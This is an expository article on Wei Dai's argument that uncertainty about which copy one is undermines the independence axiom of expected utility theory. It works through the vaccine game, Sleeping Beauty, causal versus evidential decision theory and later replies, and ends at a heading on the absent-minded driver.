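# Wei Dai's copying argument against the independence axiom

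## The independence axiom and uncertainty about which copy you are

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. In this theory, a rational person gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and multiplies it by the outcome's probability. They add up the results for each option and pick the option with the highest total. Economists and philosophers usually defend this rule by deriving it from a few conditions on preference. The derivation relies most on one of these conditions, the independence axiom. Roughly, the axiom requires that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a chance of A to the same chance of B, when C happens otherwise in both cases.

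Wei Dai is a programmer who wrote the Crypto++ library and proposed b-money, a digital cash scheme that the bitcoin white paper later cited. In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, he argued that the independence axiom does not seem to make sense when you are unsure of your own place in the world, for instance which of two copies of yourself you are. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates the post to 7 June 2009, about two months before the 13 August post in which Dai introduced what became updateless decision theory. He had searched the web for "indexical uncertainty" together with the name of the axiom and found nothing, so he asked readers whether he was the first to notice the problem, had missed something, or had used the wrong search terms.

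### Lotteries and the axiom

A lottery, in this literature, is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. "Paris for certain" counts as a lottery with a single outcome, and the prize in one lottery may be a ticket in another. The independence axiom is this condition:

Under the independence axiom, you prefer A to B exactly when you prefer "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", for every C and every p above zero.

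The HET Website's *The Early Debates*, a history of how economists argued over the axiom, has an example with two travel agencies. One gives you a free ticket to Paris, the other a free ticket to London, and you prefer Paris. Both agencies then change their offer to an 80 percent chance of the ticket and a 20 percent chance of a book of vouchers for London theatres. This gives you no reason to switch to the London agency. The vouchers would go well with a trip to London, but you only get them if you don't get the ticket.

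Suppose that Paris has utility 10 for you, London 6 and the vouchers 1. The Paris agency's offer has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, and the London agency's has 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5. Replacing the vouchers with a prize worth 100 raises the totals to 28 and 24.8. The gap is 3.2 both times because the third prize adds the same amount to each side. In general, the gap between the two mixtures is p × (u(A) − u(B)), where u is utility, so it doesn't depend on C.

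### What the axiom does in the theorem

Anyone who calculates this way automatically satisfies the independence axiom. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, started instead from preferences alone and looked for conditions that would imply this calculation.

*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) gives the modern list of the theorem's conditions, which has three besides independence. Completeness requires that, of any two lotteries, you consider at least one to be as good as the other. Transitivity requires that if you consider X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then you consider X at least as good as Z. Continuity requires that if you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, then you prefer some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefer Y to some other gamble between them. This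 rules out a prize so good that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. The theorem needs only the forward half of independence, which is that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a mixture containing A to the same mixture with B in place of A.

If your preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function u such that you rank lotteries by the quantity

U = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ),

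where o₁ to oₙ are the outcomes and p₁ to pₙ their probabilities. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. That definition matters a great deal for Dai's argument, because "I get vaccine A" may or may not be such a description.

The utilities are derived from the preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and you are indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. A scale from 1 to 5, with Bangkok at 4, would work equally well, because only the ratios between differences in utility are meaningful.

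The independence axiom makes U linear in the probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from Amsterdam to Cardiff raises the value of the lottery by the same amount, whatever else is in it. The HET Website's history illustrates this with a triangle in which each point is a lottery over three outcomes. Independence requires the lines that connect equally good lotteries to be straight and parallel.

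Under the axiom, you can't prefer a fair coin toss between A and B to getting A for certain and also to getting B for certain. Dai's example relies on this consequence. With B in place of C and p = 1/2, the axiom implies that you prefer the toss to B exactly when you prefer A to B, because "B with probability 1/2, otherwise B" is just B. With A in place of C, it implies that you prefer the toss to A exactly when you prefer B to A. Someone who ranked the toss above both would therefore have to prefer A to B and also B to A, which is a contradiction.

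Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the independence axiom. Fishburn and Wakker traced its history in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995) and found that its absence from von Neumann and Morgenstern's book "caused great confusion" for several years. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit statements in 1950. In 1952 Edmond Malinvaud explained that von Neumann and Morgenstern had implicitly assumed independence by mixing whole classes of equally good lotteries instead of single lotteries.

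### Only one world is actual

The book already gave the usual reason for accepting the axiom, though. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stressed that alternatives in a lottery are "mutually exclusive", so one cannot complement another. Fishburn and Wakker explain complementarity by saying that a left shoe is worth more to somebody who has the right one. But a lottery that yields a left shoe or a right shoe never yields a pair, so the right shoe you might have won adds no value to the left shoe you got. The economist Paul Samuelson, who had hesitated over the axiom, reported that "much brooding over the magic words" had persuaded him to accept it.

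Dai gives the same reason in terms of possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might be. If p is the probability that a certain world is the actual one, independence requires that what you prefer in that world not depend on what happens in the others. "Why should it," he asks, "if only one possible world is actual?" In practice, this lets you work out how good a choice would be in each possible world separately, then average the results.

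Critics had attacked the axiom long before 2009, most famously with a case that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people choose $1 million for certain over a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many also choose a 10 percent chance of $5 million over an 11 percent chance of $1 million. The two problems differ only in an 89 percent chance that both options share, which yields $1 million in the first problem and nothing in the second, so people who make both choices violate independence. Gustafsson argues that they are irrational, because some sequence of choices would force them to act against their own preferences. Others defend them, some on the grounds that missing a near-certain million hurts more than missing a long shot.

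That dispute is about whether a prize you failed to win may affect how you value the one you got. Neither side needs to assume that anyone receives the missed prize, but Dai's doubt about the axiom starts from cases where someone does.

### Not knowing which one you are

Ordinary uncertainty is about what the world is like, such as how a coin landed. Indexical uncertainty is about who, where or when you are in a world, and it can remain after all ordinary uncertainty is resolved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* retells a case by the philosopher John Perry, in which an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. He could learn every fact in both books and still not know that he is the man in the biography, or where in the library he is.

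Copying produces the same predicament more cleanly. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga describes a man, Al, whom researchers duplicate overnight. In the morning Al and the duplicate wake in matching surroundings with the same apparent memories. Al knew the plan beforehand, so he is certain about what the world contains but cannot tell which of the two he is.

Elga holds that Al should assign probability 1/2 to being Al and 1/2 to being the duplicate, and his argument doesn't rest only on the apparent symmetry between the two. It adds a coin toss that has a 10 percent chance of heads and no effect on the copying. When Al wakes, he should still give heads 10 percent, and learning that he is Al should not change that. Elga also claims, more contentiously, that Al should stay at 10 percent if he learns "either it was heads and I am Al, or it was tails and I am the duplicate".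 The only assignment that meets all three conditions gives 5 percent each to "heads and I am Al" and "heads and I am the duplicate", and 45 percent each to the corresponding tails possibilities.

Forgetting can create the same kind of uncertainty as copying. In Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000), researchers put you to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake you once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake you on Monday, give you a drug that makes you forget that waking, and wake you again on Tuesday. When you wake, how confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

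Many people answer 1/2, since the coin is fair and you knew all along that you would wake. Elga answers 1/3. When you wake, it is either Monday and the coin lands heads, Monday and it lands tails, or Tuesday and it lands tails. Given tails, nothing distinguishes the two days for you, so they deserve equal probability. Given Monday, heads and tails also deserve equal probability, because the researchers could just as well toss the coin after Monday's waking, and you should give a fair coin that hasn't been tossed a 1/2 chance of landing heads. All three possibilities are therefore equally probable, so heads has probability 1/3. Whichever answer is right, Monday-and-tails and Tuesday-and-tails belong to the same possible world and differ only in where you are in it.

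Dai had come to these questions years earlier by thinking about copying. In a comment under his *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012), he recalled that in 1997 he had no interest in AI and was thinking about how people would handle probabilities once mind copying became possible. On 20 September 1997 he posted a puzzle to the Extropians mailing list, titled *copying related probability question* (Dai 1997). You take a sleeping pill, and an experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he makes an exact copy of you and wakes you both in identical rooms. If it lands tails, he makes no copy and wakes you alone. What is the probability that you are the clone, and what is the probability that the coin landed heads?

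Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997), replying the next day, kept the probability of heads at 1/2, which made the probability of being the clone 1/4. Dai preferred 2/3 for heads and 1/3 for being the clone, and he argued from two premises. First, if you learn that you are the original, heads should have probability 1/2, because the coin has at most rearranged some matter out of your sight, as if it had decided whether somebody boiled a glass of water. Second, given heads, you are as likely to be the clone as the original. The first premise makes the probability of "heads and not the clone" half that of "not the clone", and the second makes it half that of heads, so "not the clone" and heads are equally probable. Being the clone, which can happen only on heads, is half as probable as heads. Since the probabilities of being and not being the clone add up to one, the probability of being the clone is 1/3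 and that of heads is 2/3.

A day later Dai added a bet. By Yudkowsky's figures, an original who learns that he is the original assigns heads a probability of 1/3 and should accept a bet that loses him $3 on heads and wins him $1.50 on tails. There is one original per toss and the coin is fair, so the experimenter makes an average of 75 cents a round. So in 1997 Dai still treated the probability of being a particular copy as an ordinary probability that could guide bets.

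Dai (2002) withdrew an earlier attack on the self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you were randomly selected from all the observers like you. He now thought the bad result came from leaving out game theory, which the case required because the copies' decisions interacted, even though the copies had the same preferences.

### The practice Dai questions

In a comment under the 2009 post, Dai described what he took to be the standard approach to indexical uncertainty, which is to treat it like any other kind. You work out a probability of being at each location and then maximise expected utility. The philosopher David Lewis had endorsed this approach. He proposed replacing possible worlds with centred worlds, each a possible world with a marked individual and time, and he answered "Not much" to the question of what then happens to decision theory. Elga quotes the remark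 to correct it, but his correction concerns how beliefs should change over time and doesn't alter the rule for choosing.

Elga's Dr. Evil example illustrates the rule. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when he gets a message saying that his enemies have made a duplicate of him, in a replica of the base, and will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. The duplicate is reading the same message. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should assign probability 1/2 to being the duplicate. If abandoning the plan would lower his utility by 10 and torture would lower it by 100, his expected utility is 1/2 × (−10) + 1/2 × 0 = −5 if he surrenders and 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × (−100) = −50 if he refuses, so he should surrender.

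This sum has the same form as the one in the travel agency example, but it is taken over locations instead of possible worlds. Each term covers what happens at one location and ignores the other. This is acceptable here because Dr. Evil cares only about himself and his plans, so his duplicate's fate doesn't affect how much he minds his own. But the argument for ignoring the other terms was that at most one of the alternatives is actual, and Dr. Evil and his duplicate both exist. If Dr. Evil wanted something for himself only if his duplicate went without it, he couldn't assign a value to what happens at his own location without knowing what happens at the other. The same is true in Dai's test case, in which two copies each press a button that gives a vaccine.

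The contents of each term also depend on how one counts the consequences of a choice. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you should judge a choice by what it causes. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you should judge it by what you can expect given that you make it. The two theories usually recommend the same choice, but they can disagree when you have copies, because your pressing a button does not cause your copy in the next room to press the same one but is very good evidence that he does.

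## The vaccine game and what it is meant to show

The independence axiom lets you value a choice in each possible world separately, because only one of those worlds is actual. But if the alternatives are locations in one world, such as "I am the original" and "I am the clone", somebody is at each of them. In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, Dai distinguished two ways in which what happens at one location can matter at the other. In a physical interaction, events at one location change the effect of a choice at the other, so "the consequences of a choice at a location" has no definite meaning. In a preferential interaction, the consequences at each location may be definite, but how much you value them depends on what happens at the other. In both cases, you can't value the choice at each location separately and then average the results.

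### When one press changes what another does

Dai's post gave no example of physical interaction, but a reader supplied one in the comments. You enter a room with two buttons. Button X pays $100 with probability p each time you press it. Button Y pays $150 with the same probability, but only if it hasn't already paid. You press one button, forget doing so, and return to press a second time. You can't tell the two visits apart, so unless you can randomise, you will press the same button both times.

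Pressing X twice is worth 2p × $100 on average. Pressing Y twice pays out at most once, with probability 1 − (1 − p)², so it is worth (2p − p²) × $150 on average. The value of Y minus the value of X is $50 × p(2 − 3p), so Y is better when p is below 2/3 and X is better above it. At p = 0.5, Y is worth $112.50 and X is worth $100. At p = 0.9, Y is worth $148.50 and X is worth $180.

If you press Y on both visits, the chance that Y pays $150 on a given visit is p(1 − p/2), because there is a probability of 1/2 that this is your second visit and, if it is, a probability p that your first press used up the prize. When p is 0.9, the chance is 0.495. If you press X on the other visit instead, the chance is 0.9. Someone who valued each visit on its own would overlook this dependence, see a chance p of $150 against the same chance of $100, and press Y whatever p was.

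The reader concluded that the axiom doesn't apply to X and Y, and so isn't violated, because the buttons don't offer their prizes with equal probability once you account for not knowing which visit this is. That fits Dai's claim that the consequences of a choice at a location are ill-defined, since Y has no fixed lottery until you specify what you do on the other visit. Location probabilities are still useful, though, because the probability of 1/2 for each visit enters the calculation and helps give the right answer.

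### Wanting your copy to get something else

Dai described a case of preferential interaction years before he gave it that name. His message *SSA and game theory* (2002), where he first said that such cases need game theory, describes a game with a person S and two copies of S. If both copies choose option 1, one wins S a good television and the other wins S a stereo. If both choose option 2, one wins S a worse television and the other a good one. S prefers the good television to the worse one and the worse one to the stereo, but would rather have a television and a stereo than two televisions. Neither copy knows which prizes depend on its own choice.

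A copy that valued its own prize in isolation would choose option 2, because both options give it an even chance of winning the good television, and the worse television beats the stereo. S would then end up with two televisions. Hal Finney, another member of the mailing list, was confused by the set-up and asked how S was related to the copies and why they should care what S won.

The vaccine game avoids that confusion because the copies themselves get the prizes. Dai added it after a reader voted the post down for its "lack of meaningful example". Someone copies you while you sleep, and the two of you wake up in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A to whoever presses it, and button B gives them vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. Your goal is for at least one of you to get a vaccine that works.

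So you press C. Your copy has the same memories, goal and buttons, so you can expect him to press C too, and together you will have taken both vaccines.

The choice is obvious, but it is hard to derive from the standard procedure, which requires you to specify the consequences of each button at each location. If you use local consequences, pressing A has the consequence "I get vaccine A", which has no utility of its own because you would rather have whichever vaccine your copy doesn't get.

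You could use global consequences instead, so that pressing A has the consequence "both of us get vaccine A". This has a definite utility, but it is the same whether you are the original or the clone. The same is true of pressing C, whose consequence is "the original gets A and the clone gets B". Suppose that a note in your room makes you 99 percent sure that you are the original. The expected utility of pressing C is 0.99 times its utility if you are the original, plus 0.01 times its utility if you are the clone. Since those two utilities are equal, the sum is the utility you started with, and the probability that you are the original doesn't affect the decision.

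Dai had already recommended working with global consequences in *no need for anthropic reasoning* (February 2001), where he proposed judging each choice by what would follow "if all instances of you were to make that choice". He wanted to avoid a problem in anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that you are one observer among many. Such reasoning needs a reference class, the set of observers you should count yourself among, and there was no settled way to choose one. Dai pointed out that most proposals exclude non-sentient beings, and asked how a non-sentient oracle, built to accomplish some goal, could use a theory of everything.

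The dilemma depends on what the copies want. Suppose that each cares only about his own immunity, and that there is a 0.9 probability that A is the vaccine that works and a 0.1 probability that B is. "I get vaccine A" is then worth 0.9 whatever happens in the other room. Pressing C is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 to someone who gives equal probability to being the original and the clone, so he should press A. If he became certain that he was the original, C would be as good as A. With selfish copies, the standard procedure works and the probability of being the original matters, as it did for Dr. Evil. Armstrong (2017) found more generally, in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, that the right decision in Sleeping Beauty and related problems changes with whether the agents are selfish or altruistic towards each other.

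Dai also stated the dilemma generally. In "A with probability p, otherwise C", p was originally the probability of a possible world, and A was what your choice would bring about in that world. If p is instead the probability of a location within a world, A would have to be what your choice brings about at that location, but a world has no sharp boundaries between its locations. If A is still what your choice brings about in the whole world, the expression assigns two different total outcomes to one world, which Dai called "nonsensical".

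### The derivation from the axiom

None of this contradicts the independence axiom yet. When a reader asked what problem with the axiom the game illustrated, Dai replied with a short derivation. Let A be "I'm immunised with vaccine A", B be "I'm immunised with vaccine B", and p be the probability of being the original. Dai substituted first A and then B for C in the axiom.

With A in place of C, the axiom implies that you prefer A to B exactly when you prefer

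pA + (1 − p)A to pB + (1 − p)A.

Dai takes the first term of each expression as what the original gets and the second as what the clone gets. You would then have to prefer both copies getting A to the original getting B and the clone getting A. You don't have that preference in the game, because the mixed outcome is sure to include the vaccine that works.

With B in place of C, the axiom implies that you prefer A to B exactly when you prefer

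pA + (1 − p)B to pB + (1 − p)B.

Here you would have to prefer giving the original A and the clone B to giving both of them B, and in the game you do. But under the axiom, each comparison holds exactly when you prefer A to B, so they must either both hold or both fail.

A reader objected that Dai was assuming a preference for A over B, when he had himself explained that no such preference makes sense here. The derivation doesn't need that assumption, because the two comparisons should hold or fail together. Both should hold if you prefer A to B, and both should fail if you don't, whether because you are indifferent or because the question of which you prefer has no answer.

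The derivation depends on Dai's reading of the two expressions. Only one part of an ordinary lottery occurs, whereas here both do. Readers challenged that step, one by restating the game as a simple coordination problem, and in 2024 Dai conceded that the game may be a stronger argument against causal decision theory than against the axiom.

### The game in numbers

Dai gave no probabilities for the game, so suppose that exactly one of the two vaccines works, and that it is A with probability q. If both copies press the same button, button A succeeds with probability q, B with probability 1 − q, and C with certainty. The chance of success for each way of distributing the vaccines is as follows.

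| Original gets | Clone gets | Chance that at least one is protected |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | q |
| B | B | 1 − q |
| A | B | 1 |
| B | A | 1 |

The standard procedure would assign one value to the vaccine the original gets and another to the vaccine the clone gets, then add them. The two outcomes where the copies get the same vaccine would then have the same total value as the two where they get different ones, because each pair of outcomes gives each copy each vaccine once. But the values of the outcomes with matching vaccines add up to 1, and the values of those with different vaccines add up to 2. No separate values for the original and the clone can produce these totals, whatever the probability of being the original, because that probability only changes how much each copy's vaccine counts.

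One commenter made a similar point by counting. If two players each have three buttons, they can make nine joint decisions, but listing each player's decisions separately gives only six items to value. When the decisions depend on each other, six values may not be enough to express what you want.

Now take away button C and give each copy his own random device, which picks A with probability r. The copies fail only if both take the useless vaccine. When A is the one that works, this happens with probability (1 − r)², and when B is, with probability r². The chance of success is therefore

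1 − q(1 − r)² − (1 − q)r² = −r² + 2qr + (1 − q).

The chance of success is highest at r = q, when each copy presses A with the same probability that A works. If the vaccines are equally likely to work, each copy should toss a fair coin, which succeeds with probability 0.75, compared with 0.5 if both press A or both press B. If A works with probability 0.9, each copy should press A with probability 0.9, which raises the chance of success to 0.91, from 0.9 if both always press A. A fair coin would lower it to 0.75.

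In an ordinary lottery between "press A" and "press B", by contrast, a single random device decides for both copies. The chance of success is then rq + (1 − r)(1 − q). This is linear in r, so randomizing can never do better than choosing the better button. Using separate devices adds r(1 − r) to the chance of success. The entire gain comes from cases where the copies take different vaccines, which happens with probability 2r(1 − r). A single device never produces that outcome, and neither "I get vaccine A" nor "I get vaccine B" describes it.

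### What a location probability would be for

Dai concluded that the "probability of being at a location" would "have to acquire an instrumental meaning in an extended decision theory". A quantity's instrumental meaning comes from its role in making decisions. The probability that a coin lands heads has such a meaning because you use it to decide how much weight to give to what happens on heads. In the vaccine game, the probability of being the original has no such meaning. Dai thought that until someone gave probabilities of this kind an instrumental meaning, it was "not completely clear what people are really arguing about" in papers on Sleeping Beauty and the simulation argument.

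In 1997 he had used a bet to argue for his own answer to a puzzle of this type. Sleeping Beauty clearly shows the trouble with bets. Elga gives heads a probability of 1/3, while David Lewis defended 1/2 in a reply to Elga that *Sleeping Beauty and the Red Dice* (Downey 2016) discusses. Suppose that each time you wake, you may take a bet that wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails. On tails you wake twice and lose twice, so the bet breaks even in the long run. With Elga's 1/3, you get this result by considering one bet at a time: 1/3 × $2 − 2/3 × $1 = 0. With 1/2, you also get it if you remember that you will bet twice on tails: 1/2 × $2 − 1/2 × $2 = 0.

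The two answers give the same advice as long as each is used with its own way of counting. The errors come from combining one answer with the other's way of counting. A commenter on the later LessWrong post *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?* points out that somebody who gives heads a probability of 1/3 and also counts both bets on tails would bet at odds of 1 to 4 instead of 1 to 2, and lose money on average.

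Another example in that thread adds a physical interaction. At each waking, Beauty sends her brother advice about a bet that wins $90 on heads and loses $100 on tails, and a message sent on Tuesday erases Monday's. He should decline, because with a fair coin he would lose $5 on average. If Beauty follows Elga, she ignores Monday-and-tails, where her message has no effect, and finds the two remaining possibilities equally likely, so she advises against the bet. If she gives heads 1/2 and splits the rest evenly between the two tails wakings, ignoring Monday-and-tails leaves heads twice as likely as tails, and she wrongly recommends the bet. The example's author counts this against 1/2. A reader replied that someone who answers 1/2 should think of a second coin as deciding which of the tails wakings "counts", in which case Monday-and-tails stays in the calculation and Beauty gives the right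 advice. They disagreed about which possibilities to include, and the bet alone couldn't settle that.

One of Dai's commenters argued that Sleeping Beauty poses no difficulty because its branches don't interact, so expected utility maximisation will solve it for any monetary rewards attached to the answers. That is true of money, which adds up from one waking to the next. But you can do the calculation on Sunday night using only the coin's probability of 1/2, without assigning any probability to its being Monday or Tuesday.

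The philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument has a similar gap. If a world contains far more simulated people with experiences like yours than unsimulated ones, the argument gives you a high probability of being simulated, which is a probability of being at a location. Someone who cares only about what happens to himself can use that probability as Dr. Evil did, to weigh one possible fate against another. Someone who cares about how things go for all of these people together has to consider what happens if everyone in his position chooses alike. He may then not need the probability that he is simulated, just as the probability of being the original is not needed in the vaccine game.

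## Replies: is the axiom at fault, or the description of the outcomes?

In the comments on *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, cousin_it answered the vaccine game with a version that has no copies. Two people sit in separate empty rooms, each with three buttons labelled "1", "2" and "my room number". Neither knows their own room number, only that the two numbers differ. If they press buttons that stand for different numbers, both get $100. Otherwise they get nothing. Both should press "my room number", and cousin_it asked what was so interesting about that.

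Dai replied that the paradox had disappeared because game theory accounts for how the players' choices interact, which was his point. The solution looks nothing like an expected utility calculation over locations. It doesn't use the probability of being in a particular room, so he asked whether such probabilities mean anything.

He slightly overstated this. Suppose you expect the other player to press "my room number". If you do the same, you are certain to win. If you press "1" instead, you win only if you are in room 1, so your chance of winning is your probability of being there. A note that made you 99 percent sure you were in room 1 would raise that chance from 50 to 99 percent. Pressing "my room number" would still be better, but the probability determines how much pressing "1" would reduce your chance of winning.

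The restatement also leaves out the fact that identical copies in identical rooms have no way to settle on pressing different buttons. Two strangers could win just as well if one pressed "1" and the other "2", and neither would then gain by switching.

Vladimir Nesov was the commenter who compared nine joint decisions with six separate ones. In cousin_it's game, the nine joint decisions have these winnings for each player:

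| | Room 2 presses "1" | Room 2 presses "2" | Room 2 presses "my room number" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 presses "1" | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Room 1 presses "2" | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Room 1 presses "my room number" | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Separate values for each player's three buttons can't add up to this table, so the list of six buttons can't express what the players want. Separate values for the original and the clone failed in the same way in the vaccine game. Nesov added that the probability of being a certain player has a clear meaning only in the list of six, where it is the total weight on that player's three buttons. Each of the table's nine cells involves both players, so no cell belongs to just one of them.

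Another reader thought the existing theory needed no repair. On this view, a complete description of the world must specify who you are, so "I am the original" and "I am the clone" are different states, and you can value each one separately. In the vaccine game, this works only if each state includes what happens to the other copy. But then you are valuing global consequences again, and the location probability has no role.

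### The 2024 exchange

In March 2024, in comments under the LessWrong post *The Solution to Sleeping Beauty*, Dai still cited preferential interaction as a violation of independence. That month, a reader of his 2009 post told him that the vaccine game seemed compatible with the axiom. The axiom would forbid preferring button C to both A and B if C were a mixture of the two, but the reader argued that getting "either vaccine A or B, but the opposite of what the other guy receives" is not the same as getting either A or B.

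Dai agreed, at least under EDT. If you press C, that is strong evidence that your copy does too, so you can expect an even chance of "I get A and he gets B" and "I get B and he gets A". If you press A, you can expect both of you to get A, and likewise for B. Since C is not a gamble between those two outcomes, the axiom allows you to prefer it to both.

He thought he had been "uncritically assuming CDT" in 2009 because he took it to be the mainstream academic theory. Under CDT, he reasoned, you consider only what your own button press causes, so pressing C gives you an even chance of A or B. This is a mixture of what the other two buttons cause, so strictly preferring it would violate independence. You could avoid the violation by saying that you value C having been pressed, but this seemed to him "too much of a hack". He concluded that this part of the post was more of an argument against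 CDT than against independence, though after so long he had to guess why he had written it.

The reader doubted even the case against CDT, because if your copy might press C, then pressing C yourself makes it more likely that the two of you get different vaccines. Dai said he found this confusing too.

Neither of them did the calculation. Suppose exactly one vaccine works, and it is equally likely to be A or B. Your copy presses C with probability c, and otherwise is equally likely to press A or B. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you treat c as fixed because your press doesn't affect your copy's.

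If you press A, your copy gets B half the time, whatever c is. You succeed if A works, or if B works and he has it, so the chance is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. Pressing B gives the same result. If you press C, there is a probability c that he does too, and then you are certain to succeed. Otherwise his vaccine is unrelated to yours and the chance is 3/4. The total is

c + (1 − c) × 3/4 = 3/4 + c/4.

So CDT favours C whenever c is above zero, and independence is not violated. The trouble in Dai's version comes from describing the outcome as "I get vaccine A", which leaves out the vaccine your copy gets. CDT doesn't require that description. Your goal concerns the pair of vaccines the two of you get, and your press helps cause that pair.

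The calculation assumes that your copy has no leaning towards A or B. If you were sure that he would press A, CDT would recommend pressing B. You might then reflect that he reasons as you do and will also press B, in which case CDT would recommend A. Expecting him to press C ends this cycle, because your best response is to press C as well. EDT recommends C more directly, but the game is weak evidence against CDT.

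### The parent and the coin

The 2024 reader compared the vaccine game to a mother who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a car. *VNM expected utility theory*, which the LessWrong user Academian posted in 2010, discusses the same case. The mother is indifferent between giving the car to her son and giving it to her daughter, but prefers a fair toss to either. Under the independence axiom, she should be indifferent among all three.

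The example goes back to the economist Peter Diamond, who used it in 1967 to argue against applying the axiom to social choices. In the version in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992), a government has one indivisible good to give to one of two identical citizens. Many people would rather the government tossed a coin than simply gave the good to one of them, because the toss gives both a fair chance.

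Epstein and Segal accept this preference and drop the axiom for society's choices. Instead, they require society to prefer a fair coin toss between two options it ranks equally whenever some citizens prefer one and some the other. With a few milder conditions, this makes social welfare a quadratic function of the citizens' expected utilities. In Diamond's case, the simplest such function multiplies the two citizens' chances of getting the good. If one citizen's chance is r, the product is r(1 − r), which is highest when r = 1/2.

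The same expression, r(1 − r), gives the amount two copies gain in the vaccine game by using separate random devices instead of a shared one. That gain comes from cases in which the copies take different vaccines. But in Diamond's example, exactly one citizen gets the good with or without the toss, so the preference for tossing must depend on something other than who gets the good.

Defenders of the axiom can describe the parent's outcomes more fully. "My son gets the car after a fair toss" may be a slightly better outcome than "my son gets the car because I chose him". If the first has a utility of 10.1 and the second 10, and the same is true for the daughter, the toss has an expected utility of 10.1, and the parent can prefer it without violating the axiom.

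Academian calls this the most natural fix, but points out that it undermines the theorem, which assumes that the agent doesn't care where the probabilities come from. The theorem also requires that you can compare getting any outcome for certain with any gamble, and it is hard to see what it would mean to get "the car after a fair toss" for certain, with no toss. According to Academian, the mathematician Ethan Bolker's 1967 axioms avoid the assumption but determine the utilities less precisely.

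*On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post, raises a broader objection in a note. If you may add any feeling, context or history to an outcome, you can explain away every apparent violation of the axiom. For instance, someone who makes the usual choices in Allais's problem doesn't violate the axiom if "nothing, after turning down a sure million" counts as a different outcome from plain "nothing". The note concludes that the axiom then becomes unfalsifiable and gives no guidance.

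This objection has little force against redescribing the vaccine game, because which vaccine your copy took is an ordinary physical fact, and Dai stated the goal in terms of both copies from the start. The axiom also still rules out some preferences. If A is the more promising vaccine, so that you prefer "both get A" to "both get B", you can't also prefer a 10 percent chance of "both get B" to a 10 percent chance of "both get A" when the other 90 percent is the same in both gambles.

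Academian's second defence of the axiom is that the parent's preference for tossing is too weak to count. She may like the toss, as long as she wouldn't accept, say, a 2 percent risk of neither child getting the car to have the toss. This defence doesn't work for the vaccines. If each vaccine is equally likely to work, C is certain to protect at least one copy, while both pressing A does so only half the time. You should therefore prefer C even if it had a 40 percent chance of giving neither of you anything.

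A more basic difference between the copies and the parent's children is that both halves of the copies' "lottery" happen, whereas only one child gets the car when she tosses the coin. The point about left and right shoes applies here, and Epstein and Segal make it with a bottle of wine and a steak. If you like them equally, it makes sense not to care whether you have a 2/3 chance of the wine and a 1/3 chance of the steak or the reverse. But you may well care whether you get two-thirds of the bottle with a third of the steak or the reverse, because you consume both together. In Dai's derivation, "pA + (1 − p)B" describes this second kind of combination, which the axiom was never meant to cover.

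### When one press affects another

Dai thought in 2024 that the other half of his argument, physical interaction, might still work. The test case is the memory-loss game, in which button X can pay $100 on both visits and button Y can pay $150 only once, with probability p at each press. The reader who devised the game saw no violation of the axiom, because the buttons' true chances of paying differ.

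The final winnings support that verdict. When p is 0.9, pressing X twice gives you an 81 percent chance of $200, an 18 percent chance of $100 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Pressing Y twice gives you a 99 percent chance of $150 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. These are ordinary lotteries, and you will end up with only one of the totals. If the experimenter might cancel the game and pay you $20 instead, you would have no reason to change your preference between X and Y.

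Another example in the thread is a more direct attempt to break the axiom. Button A pays $100, B pays $1,000 if the money is still in its box, and C, which comes earlier, destroys the $1,000. You prefer B when choosing only between A and B. But if you are probably at the earlier press, where you would destroy the money, A becomes the better choice for the later press. B means a full box in the first comparison and a possibly empty one in the second, so the contradiction disappears once you describe the two separately.

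One reader wondered whether the memory-loss game was about amnesia rather than location. Others replied that another person could take the place of your earlier self, as long as neither of you knew who went first. If the two of you cooperate, can talk beforehand, and are both paid whenever either press pays out, one of you can press X and the other Y. This is worth 250p to each of you, which is always more than two presses of X are worth, and more than two presses of Y are worth when p is above 1/3.

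Someone who can't tell the visits apart can get part of this benefit by randomising. Pressing Y with probability r on each visit gives an expected payoff of 200p + 100pr − 150p²r² dollars. For p above 1/3, the best r is 1/(3p), which yields about $16.67 more than always pressing X. At p = 0.9, this means pressing Y 37 percent of the time, for an expected payoff of $196.67, compared with $180 for always pressing X.

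### The absent-minded driver

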